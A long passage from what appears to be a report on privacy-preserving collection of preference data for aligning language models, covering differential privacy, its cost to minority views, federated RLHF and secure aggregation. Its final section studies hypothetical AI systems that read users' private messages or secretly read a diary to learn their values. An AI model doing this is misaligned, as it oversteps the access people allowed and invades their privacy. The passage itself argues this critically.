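| Randomised response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

At ε = 16, randomised response changes fewer than one label in a million, so its slight advantage over training without privacy must be due to chance and doesn't show that it can protect privacy without reducing performance. Even at ε = 9, it changes fewer than one in 2,000 labels on a question with four possible answers, so the expected number of changes in the whole training set is less than one. At ε = 1, it changes just over half of them.

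A further test used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from different countries, to measure how closely a model's answers matched the public's, with 1 being a perfect match. The model scored 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. With randomised response, it scored 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5. An ε of 5 changes only about 2% of labels when there are four options, so the good result again came with little noise.

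The study's basic guarantee protects one label in the training data, and that label summarises many people's answers, so the guarantee doesn't directly protect a respondent. Someone who answered every question could in principle shift every median, and each median appears in about 20 training records. Adding up the guarantees for all 1,500 records would multiply ε by as much as 1,500. In practice one person rarely changes the median of a large group, but that protection comes from the group's size rather than the noise.

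The repeated questions also weaken the protection for the medians themselves, because randomised response changes each copy separately. At ε = 1, with four possible answers, the true median would appear on average in 9.5 of a question's 20 records, and each of the other three answers in 3.5. A model trained on all 20 could usually learn the true median. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the same ε may not give the same protection under different mechanisms, and that large values of ε offer limited protection in practice.

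### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits how much a person's own data can reveal about them, but it still allows a developer to learn about groups. Suppose a developer finds, from a model trained with a small ε, that 90% of people who prefer spiritual replies also prefer cautious answers about abortion. Anyone who knows that a person likes spiritual replies can guess that person's view on abortion, even if that person refused to take part.

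Prompts can also contain private information. A method that protects only labels, such as PrivDPO, would leave the message from the engineer with Parkinson's disease unprotected. Protecting the whole record would cover that message, but the guarantee would weaken if the engineer mentioned the illness in 20 conversations. Protecting everything the engineer wrote would cover all 20, but not a message from the engineer's sister asking the chatbot how to help.

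## What the noise costs people with rare views

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can change a result, while pluralistic alignment aims to make unusual people count. These aims conflict outright only when just one person holds a view. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to include one person who wants spiritual replies or no such person. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, someone who saw the result could correctly guess which was true at most 73% of the time.

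A group can have more influence than one person. Ten people who share a view can together shift an observer's odds by a factor of up to exp(10), or about 22,000. The observer can therefore learn that the view exists while learning little about whether any particular person holds it. Whether this happens depends on how many people the developer asks and who adds the noise.

### A view held by one person in 100

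Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether they hold a view that 1% of the population shares. About ten of them do. If each person's device randomises the answer at ε = 1, about seven of the ten will report the view, and so will about 266 of the 990 who don't hold it. Even after the usual correction, chance variation in the number of false reports is large enough to hide the seven true ones.

The table gives the standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of the random error and about half the 95% margin of error.

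| How the developer protects answers | People asked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,000 | 0.31 points |
| A trusted collector adds noise to the total | 1,000 | 0.35 points |
| Each device randomises the answer | 1,000 | 3.05 points |
| Each device randomises the answer | 100,000 | 0.31 points |

With 1,000 randomised answers, an estimate of 4% or even −2% would be unremarkable, so the view can't be detected. With 100,000, it shows up clearly. A trusted collector needs only 1,000 people, because the noise it adds is about 0.14 percentage points, less than half the sampling error of 0.31.

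Randomising answers before collection multiplies the sample needed by about 94 for a view held by 1% of people, compared with 4.7 for an evenly split question. A company with millions of users could ask that many people, but a citizens' panel is too small, so its organisers would have to persuade participants to trust them with their true answers.

Even a trusted collector has trouble answering more detailed questions accurately. If it asks the ten people which of two replies they prefer, noise of 1.4 people amounts to 14 percentage points, on top of the large sampling error from asking only ten.

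### Why private training can hurt small groups

Training a model with differential privacy can add bias as well as random error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with pictures of handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in the training data to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

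Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either gradient shrinking or noise alone, so the damage came mostly from combining them. A typical batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s, and the model fitted them badly, which made their gradients long. Shrinking those gradients removed most of the 8s' influence, and the noise obscured much of what remained.

The researchers found similar effects in other tasks. When they trained models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, privacy reduced accuracy much more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 examples. When the task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts, the private model predicted the most popular words more often. This made it better for users with extremely small vocabularies and worse for those with moderate ones.

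Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, attribute most of the harm to a change in the direction of training. If DP-SGD shortens some people's gradients more than others', the sum shifts away from the direction their data supports. This error recurs at every step, while noise is random and tends to cancel out over many steps.

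The same thing could happen with DPO. Suppose 99 people prefer the secular reply and one prefers the spiritual reply. Each choice pulls the model toward the preferred reply, with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. Ordinary training settles when the model gives the spiritual reply a 1% chance of being preferred, because 99 pulls of 0.01 then balance one pull of 0.99.

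If DP-SGD shrinks every pull above 0.1 to 0.1, the pulls balance when the 99 add up to only 0.1, or about 0.001 each. The model then gives a 0.1% chance that someone prefers the spiritual reply, a tenth of the true figure, before the developer has added any noise.

Esipova and colleagues' remedy is to shrink all the gradients in a batch by the same factor. In the example, this keeps the balance at 1%, but it also makes everyone's gradients smaller relative to the noise. The method still shortens exceptionally long gradients separately, because otherwise one record could have unlimited influence.

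They tested it on the same digits, with 8s making up about 1% of the training data and ε at 5.9. They also tested an earlier remedy, from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), which adjusts how much each group's records can contribute.

| Training method | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
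| No privacy | 98% | 84% | No |
| DP-SGD | 89% | 26% | No |
| Adjusting each group's contribution | 90% | 59% | Yes |
| Shrinking all gradients equally | 92% | 66% | No |

The new method recovered more than two thirds of the accuracy lost on 8s, without anyone recording which group a picture belonged to. But it reduces only the harm that privacy adds, so a model that already served a group badly would still do so.

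Rarity doesn't always lead to this harm. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles though they were relatively rare. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) found that across five datasets, differential privacy reduced gaps between racial groups and had mixed effects on gaps between the sexes, while lowering overall accuracy. The groups most at risk are those whose data is hard for a model to fit, and these often include small groups.

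### Whether this happens in preference training

No study appears to have measured how privacy noise affects minority preferences when developers train language models on preference data. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report average accuracy in their tests of PrivDPO. If the noise made every prediction about a 1% minority wrong, that would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Their private models scored one to three points below ordinary DPO at ε = 1, so the averages cannot show whether much of the drop came from errors about a small group.

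There is indirect evidence that noise hurts people with rare views more. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting how individual annotators will judge a text were more accurate for annotators who agreed with others. Annotators who had supplied more training data did not get significantly better predictions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that privacy protection tends to reduce accuracy most where a model was already least accurate. If both patterns hold for preference data, people with unpopular opinions would start with worse predictions and lose more accuracy when the developer adds noise.

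The size of the effect should depend on the method. PrivDPO doesn't need to shrink gradients, so it should avoid the bias in the example above, but like randomised response it needs far more data to detect a rare view. Cho and Sun's private reward model rarely shrinks gradients and adds less noise, but it requires trusting the collector. A developer could measure the effect by comparing accuracy on minority preferences with and without privacy, which would take far fewer resources than most of the experiments already published.

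### Small reservations in the US census

The best-known example of noise harming small populations comes from a trial of differential privacy for the 2020 US census, run on records from the previous census. The economist Randall Akee calculated that the method reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%, according to UCLA Luskin's *Census Change Could Reduce Indigenous Population Count, Akee Finds*. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly attributes that drop to the 2020 census itself.

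Akee presented his analysis at a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020). Another speaker, the consultant Norman DeWeaver, compared the trial files with the published 2010 counts of people who identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native. The median difference was 52% for reservations with fewer than 500 such people and 4% for larger ones. These counts help determine federal funding for housing and roads.

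Random noise alone would raise about as many counts as it lowered, but the counts for most small reservations fell. One reason was that the method worked down from states to smaller areas, and tribal areas did not fit neatly into that hierarchy. The Census Bureau acknowledged "notable problems" for tribal areas in *New Privacy-Protected Microdata Files (PPMFs)* (2020).

The other reason was how the Bureau adjusted the noisy counts. Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska suggested at the workshop that the method could not produce a count of Native residents larger than an area's total population, so where nearly everyone was Native, errors could lower the count much more easily than raise it.

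*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) explains that forbidding negative counts causes a related bias. Suppose a collector adds standard noise at ε = 1 to a count of zero and replaces any negative result with zero. The average result is 0.5, so 1,000 empty categories would gain about 500 imaginary people. If the overall total has to stay the same, the collector must subtract those people from other categories. A developer that counted supporters of many possible views and adjusted the results this way could report support for views nobody holds while undercounting the supporters of real ones.

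### What the Census Bureau changed

The Bureau gave tribal areas their own hierarchy in 2020 and later revised the way it corrected noisy counts. It also added less noise by raising ε. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives an ε of 4 for the data about people in the first four trials. The Census Bureau (2021) chose 17.14 for the final redistricting data, plus 2.47 for housing.

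The National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) examined 617 tribal areas in two trials from April 2021, which used the same method with different values of ε. Raising ε from 4.5 to 12.2 reduced the number of areas that lost more than 10% of their Native population in the trial data from 109 to 60. But the Bureau's accuracy target didn't cover the 353 areas with fewer than 500 residents.

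Gregg, Trostle and Liebler (2023), in *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data*, checked later trial files. On average, the noise hardly changed the reported Native population of tribal areas, so most of the systematic loss was gone. Counts for individual areas could still be badly wrong, from 38% too low to 20% too high. A tribe planning new housing cannot tell whether a change that large in its count is real. These figures come from 2010 data, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison for 2020 because the original counts are confidential.

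Part of the improvement came from weakening the privacy guarantee. At ε = 17.14, the formal limit allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 28 million.

### Giving minorities more weight

A developer could try to restore a minority's influence by copying its records, but copying each record ten times can weaken a guarantee of ε = 1 to ε = 10, as if each person had given ten answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation doesn't hold for records that a developer has copied or given extra weight. Recruiting ten times as many members of the minority avoids this problem because each new person has their own protection, but there may not be enough people.

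DeWeaver suggested giving small populations a larger share of the privacy budget, meaning a higher ε and less noise. At ε = 1, the noise is 1.4 people, which is 0.28% of a group of 500 but 14% of a group of ten. Reducing the smaller group's error to 0.28% would take an ε of 50, which offers almost no protection to people who are often the easiest to identify.

Some groups might still accept weaker privacy in return for better data. Akee argued that the Bureau should discuss the choice with tribal governments, for whom accurate counts might outweigh the loss of privacy. DeWeaver preferred that the government fund tribes to collect and analyse their own data. An AI developer could similarly let a religious community survey its members and decide what to share, but the community's leaders might not speak for every member.

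Group-robust training concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues combined it with DP-SGD on five datasets in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022). In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, adding privacy at about ε = 1 to ordinary training widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 56 percentage points to 77. Under group-robust training, adding privacy narrowed the gap from 51 points to 6. The researchers think the noise helped by preventing the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

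They report that privacy narrowed the gap under group-robust training on four of the five datasets. The size of the benefit varied greatly, and on blog posts the gap only fell from 0.078 to 0.077. Overall performance also fell, with accuracy on hair colour dropping from 95% to 87% and the score on American product reviews dropping from 0.90 to 0.34 out of 1. A model can treat groups equally by serving all of them badly, so developers need to check the model's performance for the minority as well as the gap.

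### Recording who belongs to the minority

Group-robust training and adjusting each group's contribution both require labeling every training record by group. Recruiting extra members of a group also requires identifying who belongs to it. When a minority is defined by its view, the group label reveals what privacy was meant to hide. For example, to protect the influence of believers who want spiritual replies, the developer would have to keep a list of believers.

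Esipova and colleagues point out that such labels create a new risk if someone steals the data, and that the law may forbid collecting them. But without any labels, a developer can't tell whether its noise harms a group. Datta and colleagues describe a similar problem in American lending, where rules against collecting demographic information can make discrimination harder to detect.

Checking for harm takes far fewer labels than correcting it during training. A developer could train on unlabelled data with equal shrinking, then test the model on a few hundred volunteers who agree to state their religion or other relevant views, while everyone else keeps theirs private. This would not protect people with rare views that the developer didn't think to recruit for.

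## Federated learning: keeping answers on people's own devices

Adding noise to each answer makes rare views hard to detect, while adding noise only to the total requires people to trust a collector with their true answers. Federated learning keeps the answers on people's own devices, which train a shared model together and send the developer only changes to that model. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed it for sensitive data on mobile phones. With preference data, a phone could train the model on its owner's choice of the spiritual reply without sending that choice to anyone.

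### One round of training

Federated averaging, the standard method, repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model for a few steps on its owner's answers.
3. Each device sends back the updated model, or just the changes.
4. The server averages what it receives, usually giving more weight to devices with more data. The result is the new shared model.

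Suppose the model is a single number, the spiritual reply's lead over the secular one, and it starts at zero. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's phones each hold one answer. Ana preferred the spiritual reply, while Ben and Chloe preferred the secular one. After one training step, Ana's phone returns a lead of 0.5 and the other two return −0.5. The average is about −0.17, so the shared model now favours the secular reply.

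If the rounds continue, the lead settles at −0.69, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a one-in-three chance that the spiritual reply is preferred. That matches the share of people who prefer it, but strong training on these scores could still make a chatbot give the secular reply almost every time. Collecting the three answers on a server would have led to the same result, because with plain averaging the majority outvotes Ana even when the answers stay on people's devices.

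### What the main systems send

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FedBis. Devices train a selector, a language model that picks the better of two replies, and send their versions to a server, which averages them. The developer uses the finished selector to label pairs of replies to its own prompts, then trains the chatbot on those labels with DPO.

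A second version, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors, each on a group of devices whose owners have similar preferences. To form the groups, each device tests every selector on some of its owner's answers and sends the server the size of the errors. The groups must be equal in size, so with three selectors, a view held by 5% of people cannot have a selector to itself. The developer then labels each pair of replies by a majority vote of the selectors, so even a group with its own selector can be outvoted on every pair.

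In one experiment, which used 53 real annotators' choices between summaries, FedBis usually did better than FedBiscuit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators having met regularly to agree on standards. The other experiment divided votes on Reddit answers among 200 simulated clients (a client is any device or organisation that takes part in the training), and neither system was clearly better. These tests therefore give little evidence that grouping helps people who disagree with the majority.

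In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each client carries out reinforcement learning on its own data and sends back changes to the main model itself. One test used film ratings from ten real people, with simulated feedback on the model's predictions. Accuracy at predicting whether someone would rate a film highly rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds, but the correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one person to 0.61 for another, so the system served some people much better than others. In a second test, the researchers split 50,000 film reviews among five simulated review sites and used a language model in place of human judges.

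*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats whole groups as clients. Each group holds the distribution of its members' answers to Pew's international surveys, trains a model to predict the group's opinions, and sends the model's weights to the server. Compared with centralised training, the federated version scored about 4% higher on matching the opinions of groups it had not trained on, and was almost equally fair between groups.

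Srewa and colleagues also report that PluralLLM converged 46% faster than centralized training, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 passes through the data. But each round included six passes on every client, so PluralLLM did more than three times as much training. Somebody must also have already collected the answers of each group's members, so the system can keep a group's data from the AI developer but not a person's answers from whoever runs the group.

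*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FedVPA-GP, a method designed to keep groups of users distinct. It adapts variational preference learning, which describes a user's tastes with a short list of numbers. Each client sends the server its model weights and a 256-byte summary of its preferences. The server groups clients by their summaries and passes the summaries on, so that each client can draw on those most like its own.

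Koo and colleagues divided Anthropic's public preference dataset among 10 to 100 simulated clients. Half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness, and the rest had only comparisons about harmlessness. With ten clients, replies from Gemma-2B trained with FedVPA-GP beat those of an untrained baseline 73% of the time on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, compared with 52% and 82% for FedBiscuit. With 100 clients, each with less data, FedVPA-GP's figures fell to 60% and 92%.

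In a test with a smaller model, the researchers reduced one group to two of the ten clients. The win rate on that group's goal stayed within two points of its level when the groups were equal in size. This is encouraging, but a fifth is a large minority. The server also stores a summary of each client's preferences, which is a small personal profile if the client is one person.

### Other ways to combine preferences

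The server can use rules other than a plain average. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compares four rules, with countries as the clients. The server sends the chatbot's answers to each country's reward model, which returns a score. It then trains the chatbot on the average score, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to countries the chatbot has served badly so far.

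They measured fairness with an index based on how much scores vary between groups:

1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

The index is 1 when all groups have the same score, even if they are all badly served. It is also fairly insensitive to gaps. If one group scores 0.9 and another 0.3, the index is still 0.8.

The table shows results from a task in which the chatbot ranked four answers to a survey question by popularity. A perfect ranking scores 1, and getting only the top answer right scores 0.4.

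| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Score of the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served group, citing a score of 0.61, but their table lists that as the rule's average score. The plain average scored slightly higher for the worst-served country. The adaptive rule becomes the plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9, so the two often behave alike. All the scores compare the chatbot's rankings with opinions that the countries' reward models predicted, which may differ from the actual survey answers.

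### What an update reveals

Ana's phone never sends her answer, but it sends an update of +0.5. Anyone who sees the update and knows how the training works can tell that she preferred the spiritual reply. Updates to a language model contain many more numbers and can reveal the text as well.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes an attack that uses a tampered adapter, a small set of extra weights that devices train instead of the whole model. The adapter looks harmless, but each training example changes a different part of it, so an attacker who sees the update can calculate the original text. The researchers tested the attack on several families of language models in a controlled setting, not on any real service. The finished model may also leak private data in the text it writes. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) examines this risk for ordinary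 fine-tuning but not for RLHF or DPO.

Devices can reduce the risk by sending less. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), clients keep their reward models private and send only scores and updates to a small shared component. Attempts to use the scores to tell whether a client's data included a particular comparison did about as well as chance. But if the client is a single person, the scores can still reveal what that person wants. A developer could send a spiritual reply and a secular one to Ana's phone and see which got the higher score.

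### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual one. In the basic method, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), every pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana and Ben's phones share the number 8, Ana and Chloe's share 3, and Ben and Chloe's share 5:

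- Ana's phone sends 0.5 + 8 + 3 = 11.5.
- Ben's phone sends −0.5 − 8 + 5 = −3.5.
- Chloe's phone sends −0.5 − 3 − 5 = −8.5.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is still −0.5. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes each masked update look completely random.

If Ben's phone loses its connection, its secret numbers no longer cancel out. Devices therefore share backup information in advance so the server can reconstruct the missing numbers. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a practical version of the method less than doubles the amount of data sent and still works if a third of the devices drop out.

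However, 1,000 devices form almost 500,000 pairs, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing the missing numbers as a major bottleneck. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each device shares secrets with only some of the others.

The method also depends on the server behaving honestly. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can recover information about one person's data no matter how many people take part.

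### What the sum hides

The developer can tell from the total of −0.5 which way to move the model, but not that Ana disagreed with the others. The total would be the same if all three had answered three times and each had chosen the secular reply twice. As with anonymous answers, the developer can't distinguish people who disagree with one another from people who each give inconsistent answers.

*CRAFT* (2026) defines a conflict as a combined update that points away from a client's own update. Applying such an update tends to make the model worse for that client. Averaging can then raise mean accuracy by improving the model for clients whose updates align with the combined one while making it worse for the others. A server that receives only the sum of clients' updates cannot check for these conflicts.

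In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, Oh and Bui (2026) warn that a model can serve a small group badly without any noticeable change in its average performance. They examined 12 benchmarks and found none that fully covered the problem. The federated learning benchmarks mostly measure how well the system runs, and the bias and safety benchmarks assume a level of access that federated learning restricts.

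A developer can recover some of this information by asking for a different sum. Each phone could send a 1 if the shared model gets most of the phone owner's answers wrong and a 0 otherwise. With secure aggregation, the developer would learn how many people the model serves badly, but not who they are. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes related methods in which each client checks for unfairness on its own data. *PrivFairFL* (2022) uses cryptography to collect totals for groups defined by attributes such as race or gender.

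Phones could also supply the linked answers needed to choose a fair default. A phone that holds two of its owner's answers can report whether the owner chose reply A both times. The number of owners who did would distinguish the split population from the indifferent one, and the link between each owner's two answers would never leave the phone.

Devices could also sort themselves into groups. Suppose the server sends each phone three models. Each phone trains the one that best predicts its owner's answers, then returns an update with a separate slot for each model, leaving the other two slots at zero. Secure aggregation gives the developer a total and a count for each slot without revealing who is in each group. The developer could then give a small group's model as much weight as a large group's.

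This would take about three times as much communication. If only one phone used a slot, the total would reveal its update. The system would therefore need a minimum group size, which would exclude the rarest views. FedBiscuit and FedVPA-GP offer less protection because their servers receive information about each client's preferences. *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (2022) points out that grouping clients by their updates also exposes those updates to the server.

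### Adding noise to the sum

Even an exact sum can reveal an individual's answer. If the developer already knows what Ben and Chloe chose, it can subtract their updates from the sum to get Ana's. Combining secure aggregation with differential privacy prevents this. Each device limits the size of its update and adds a little random noise to it before masking it.

With 1,000 devices, each one needs to add only a thousandth of the noise variance that a trusted collector would add. The developer gets results nearly as accurate as a trusted collector's, and nobody has to hand over their true answers.

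When devices drop out, their share of the noise is lost, so the others have to add extra. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each round a person takes part in, and training may take hundreds of rounds. Limiting the size of updates can reduce a minority's influence, as it does in centralised training.

### Adapting the model on the device

A shared model that favours the majority can still be useful to Ana if her phone adapts its own copy, which never has to leave the phone. Two training steps on her answer alone raise the lead from the shared model's −0.69 to 0.48, so her copy favours the spiritual reply. If 99 people in 100 had preferred the secular reply, the shared model's lead would have been −4.6 and her phone would have needed six steps.

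Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, found a similar effect in reward models. They simulated 40 clients in four groups, which differed in whether they preferred simple or advanced replies and humorous or serious ones. When the groups were equal in size, the shared model predicted only 50% of choices, no better than chance. After ten training steps on each client's own data, it predicted 93%, compared with 91% for separate models trained for each group. The opposing preferences cancelled out in the shared model, but it still learned to tell simple replies from advanced ones, which was useful for every client.

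With two groups of 15 clients and two of five, the shared model predicted 62% of choices, and ten local training steps did not improve it. Drawing clients evenly from the four groups in each round of shared training raised accuracy after ten local steps to 92%. Doubling the rounds without balancing the groups raised it to 91%, so the imbalance mainly slowed learning.

Kim and colleagues' system, FedGD, finds the groups by checking which of several models best fits each client's answers, which reveals each client's group to the server. In a test on 34 real annotators with Gemma-2B, the adapted models predicted 72.4% of choices, compared with 71.5% for plain averaging followed by the same local training, so balancing the groups made little difference.

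### Practical limits

The 34 annotators each made about 4,250 comparisons, far more than an ordinary user is likely to make. Describing a user by a few weights takes far fewer answers, and a phone could estimate those weights itself if the developer had already found the directions they apply to.

Large models are also difficult to train on a phone, but with FedBis the devices don't have to train the chatbot itself. In one test, a selector with half a billion parameters helped train a chatbot with 7 billion. Another language model rated the chatbot's summaries better than human-written ones 90% of the time, up from 77% before training. But Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on data-centre hardware, and Fan and colleagues simulated all their clients on a single graphics card. These tests don't show how well the methods would run on phones with limited memory and battery life. Oh and Bui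 write that companies now deploy federated personalisation at scale, but they don't name any AI developer that collects preferences this way.

Federated learning also protects much less if the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the company then has the prompt and both replies. Keeping the answer on the phone hides only which reply the person preferred. FedBis avoids this problem by assuming that people use a language model on their own device.

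Devices can also send false updates. If Ana's phone sent +50 instead of +0.5, the average would jump from −0.17 to about 16, and the shared model would strongly favour the spiritual reply. *SAFELearning* (2021) and *CQSA* (2026) point out that secure aggregation makes such manipulation harder to detect, because the server cannot inspect individual updates. Limiting the size of updates reduces the damage one device can do, but someone who controlled thousands of fake devices could still outvote real users. Even if the server could see the updates, rejecting those that differed too much from the rest might exclude honest ones from people with rare views.

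## Whether learning values by surveillance is itself misalignment

Critics of surveillance-based value learning say that an AI that uses it is misaligned even if it gets everyone's values right. Suppose a company wants its AI to serve everyone well, so the AI learns what people want by reading their messages, following their movements and listening in their homes, without their real consent. The company never sells the data and uses it only to give people what they want. This would still be surveillance-based value learning if the company added noise to what the AI learns or kept the raw data on people's devices.

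### What misalignment means here

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment in terms of people's preferences, broadly understood, so an AI that acts against those preferences is misaligned. Misuse is a different problem, in which the AI does what its owner wants and the owner wants something harmful. An example of misuse is an employee using the company's profiles to track down a former partner. One can test for misalignment by imagining an owner with good intentions and seeing what harm remains.

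Surveillance and misalignment can overlap, because an AI can be aligned with its owner but misaligned with the public. For an AI meant to serve everyone, the public's wishes are the ones that matter.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should be aligned with standards appropriate to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than with preferences. The two approaches can lead to different judgments about surveillance. For example, a personal assistant might secretly read the boss's diary and, as a result, buy the perfect birthday present. If only preferences matter, the assistant did well as long as the boss's pleasure outweighs the boss's dislike of the snooping. If the standards of the role matter, the assistant did wrong however good the present was, because reading the diary violates those standards.

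### Privacy as one of the values to be learned

People value privacy, so an AI that invades it to learn their values acts against one of the values it is trying to serve. How serious this is depends on what the AI gains by doing so.

Suppose an AI is 70% sure that a bereaved user wants a spiritual reply rather than a secular one. The right reply has a value of 10 to the user, and the wrong one has a value of −10. If the AI sends the spiritual reply now, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If reading the user's private messages would settle the question, the AI could send the right reply, for a value of 10. Reading the messages therefore adds 6, and the AI should do it only if the intrusion harms the user by less than that.

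An AI whose objective doesn't include privacy gives no weight to the privacy people lose when it reads their messages. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected value never expects to do worse by looking at information before it acts, if looking has no downside, because it can always ignore what it finds. If the messages pointed to the right reply only 90% of the time, following them would give an expected value of 8, a gain of 4. If they were right only 60% of the time, the AI would choose the spiritual reply whatever they contained, and its expected value would stay at 4. Without a privacy term, the AI therefore has a reason to read anything that might change its decision and no reason to leave anything unread.

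A defender can answer that the objective is at fault and that the designer should add the missing term. Assistance games allow this, since the human's reward can include a dislike of being watched. But if the AI watches people to find out who objects, it intrudes on the objectors before it learns that they object, which is also a problem for coherent extrapolated volition.

However, the AI can ask people first. Suppose reading a person's messages has a benefit of 6, but the intrusion does 2 units of harm to 90% of people and 50 to the other 10%. The average harm is 6.8, so reading everyone's messages does more harm than good. If the AI first asks for permission, and being asked annoys each person by 1, the 90% agree and the rest refuse. The average gain is then 0.9 × (6 − 2) − 1 = 2.6. Asking people directly which reply they want would be better still, with a gain of 6 − 1 = 5, provided they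 know and answer honestly.

Privacy can also be outweighed. If the harm from the wrong choice were 1,000 instead of 10, as it might be with a dangerous drug, looking would be worth 303, which is more than the harm of the intrusion even to the people who mind most. The argument therefore shows that an AI that gives privacy no weight is misaligned with everyone who values it, however well it learns their other values. It doesn't prove that watching people is always misaligned.

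### Teaching an AI privacy norms

Developers can learn how much weight to give privacy by asking people about invented cases. Tamber, Puri and colleagues did this in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) for AI agents that read a user's emails, calendar and stored memories and then send messages for the user. Such an agent might mention a medical appointment from the user's calendar when telling a colleague that a meeting has to move.

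The researchers had language models invent 1,350 situations, each with two possible messages. They then asked 599 people whether each message leaked something sensitive, whether it left out something the recipient needed, and which message was better. Two people judging the same message agreed about leaks 78% of the time, which means many of these norms are widely shared, but not all.

To train a small model, the researchers had it write four messages for each situation. A second model compared the messages in pairs, using people's comments on the two original messages, and training favoured the ones that won. The researchers penalised very short messages so that the model would not learn to protect privacy by saying almost nothing.

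| Model | Leaks something sensitive | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions to protect privacy | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training halved the small model's leaks without increasing its omissions. When the researchers instead used a reward model trained on people's judgements, leaks fell about as far, but omissions rose to 62.4%. The leak rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only situations where models had already leaked something.

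Tamber and colleagues used invented situations because collecting real ones would have violated people's privacy. Their results show that an AI can learn something about privacy norms without watching anyone. But the annotators judged only what the agent passed on, after it had already read the emails and calendar. In terms of contextual integrity, the training covers the flow of information from the agent to other people, but not from the user to the agent. An agent trained this way could learn to share nothing it shouldn't and still know everything about its user.

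### How people act when they think someone is watching

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Before then, 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, together averaged 2.78 million views a month. Afterwards they averaged 2.25 million, a fall of 19%, although reading them was legal. Researchers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because somebody may be watching.

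Surveillance explains only part of the fall. In June 2013, views of the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns dropped by about 26%, but traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by between 7% and 19%, depending on the analysis, which could be due to chance. The news could also have reached every group of readers, so a clean comparison is impossible.

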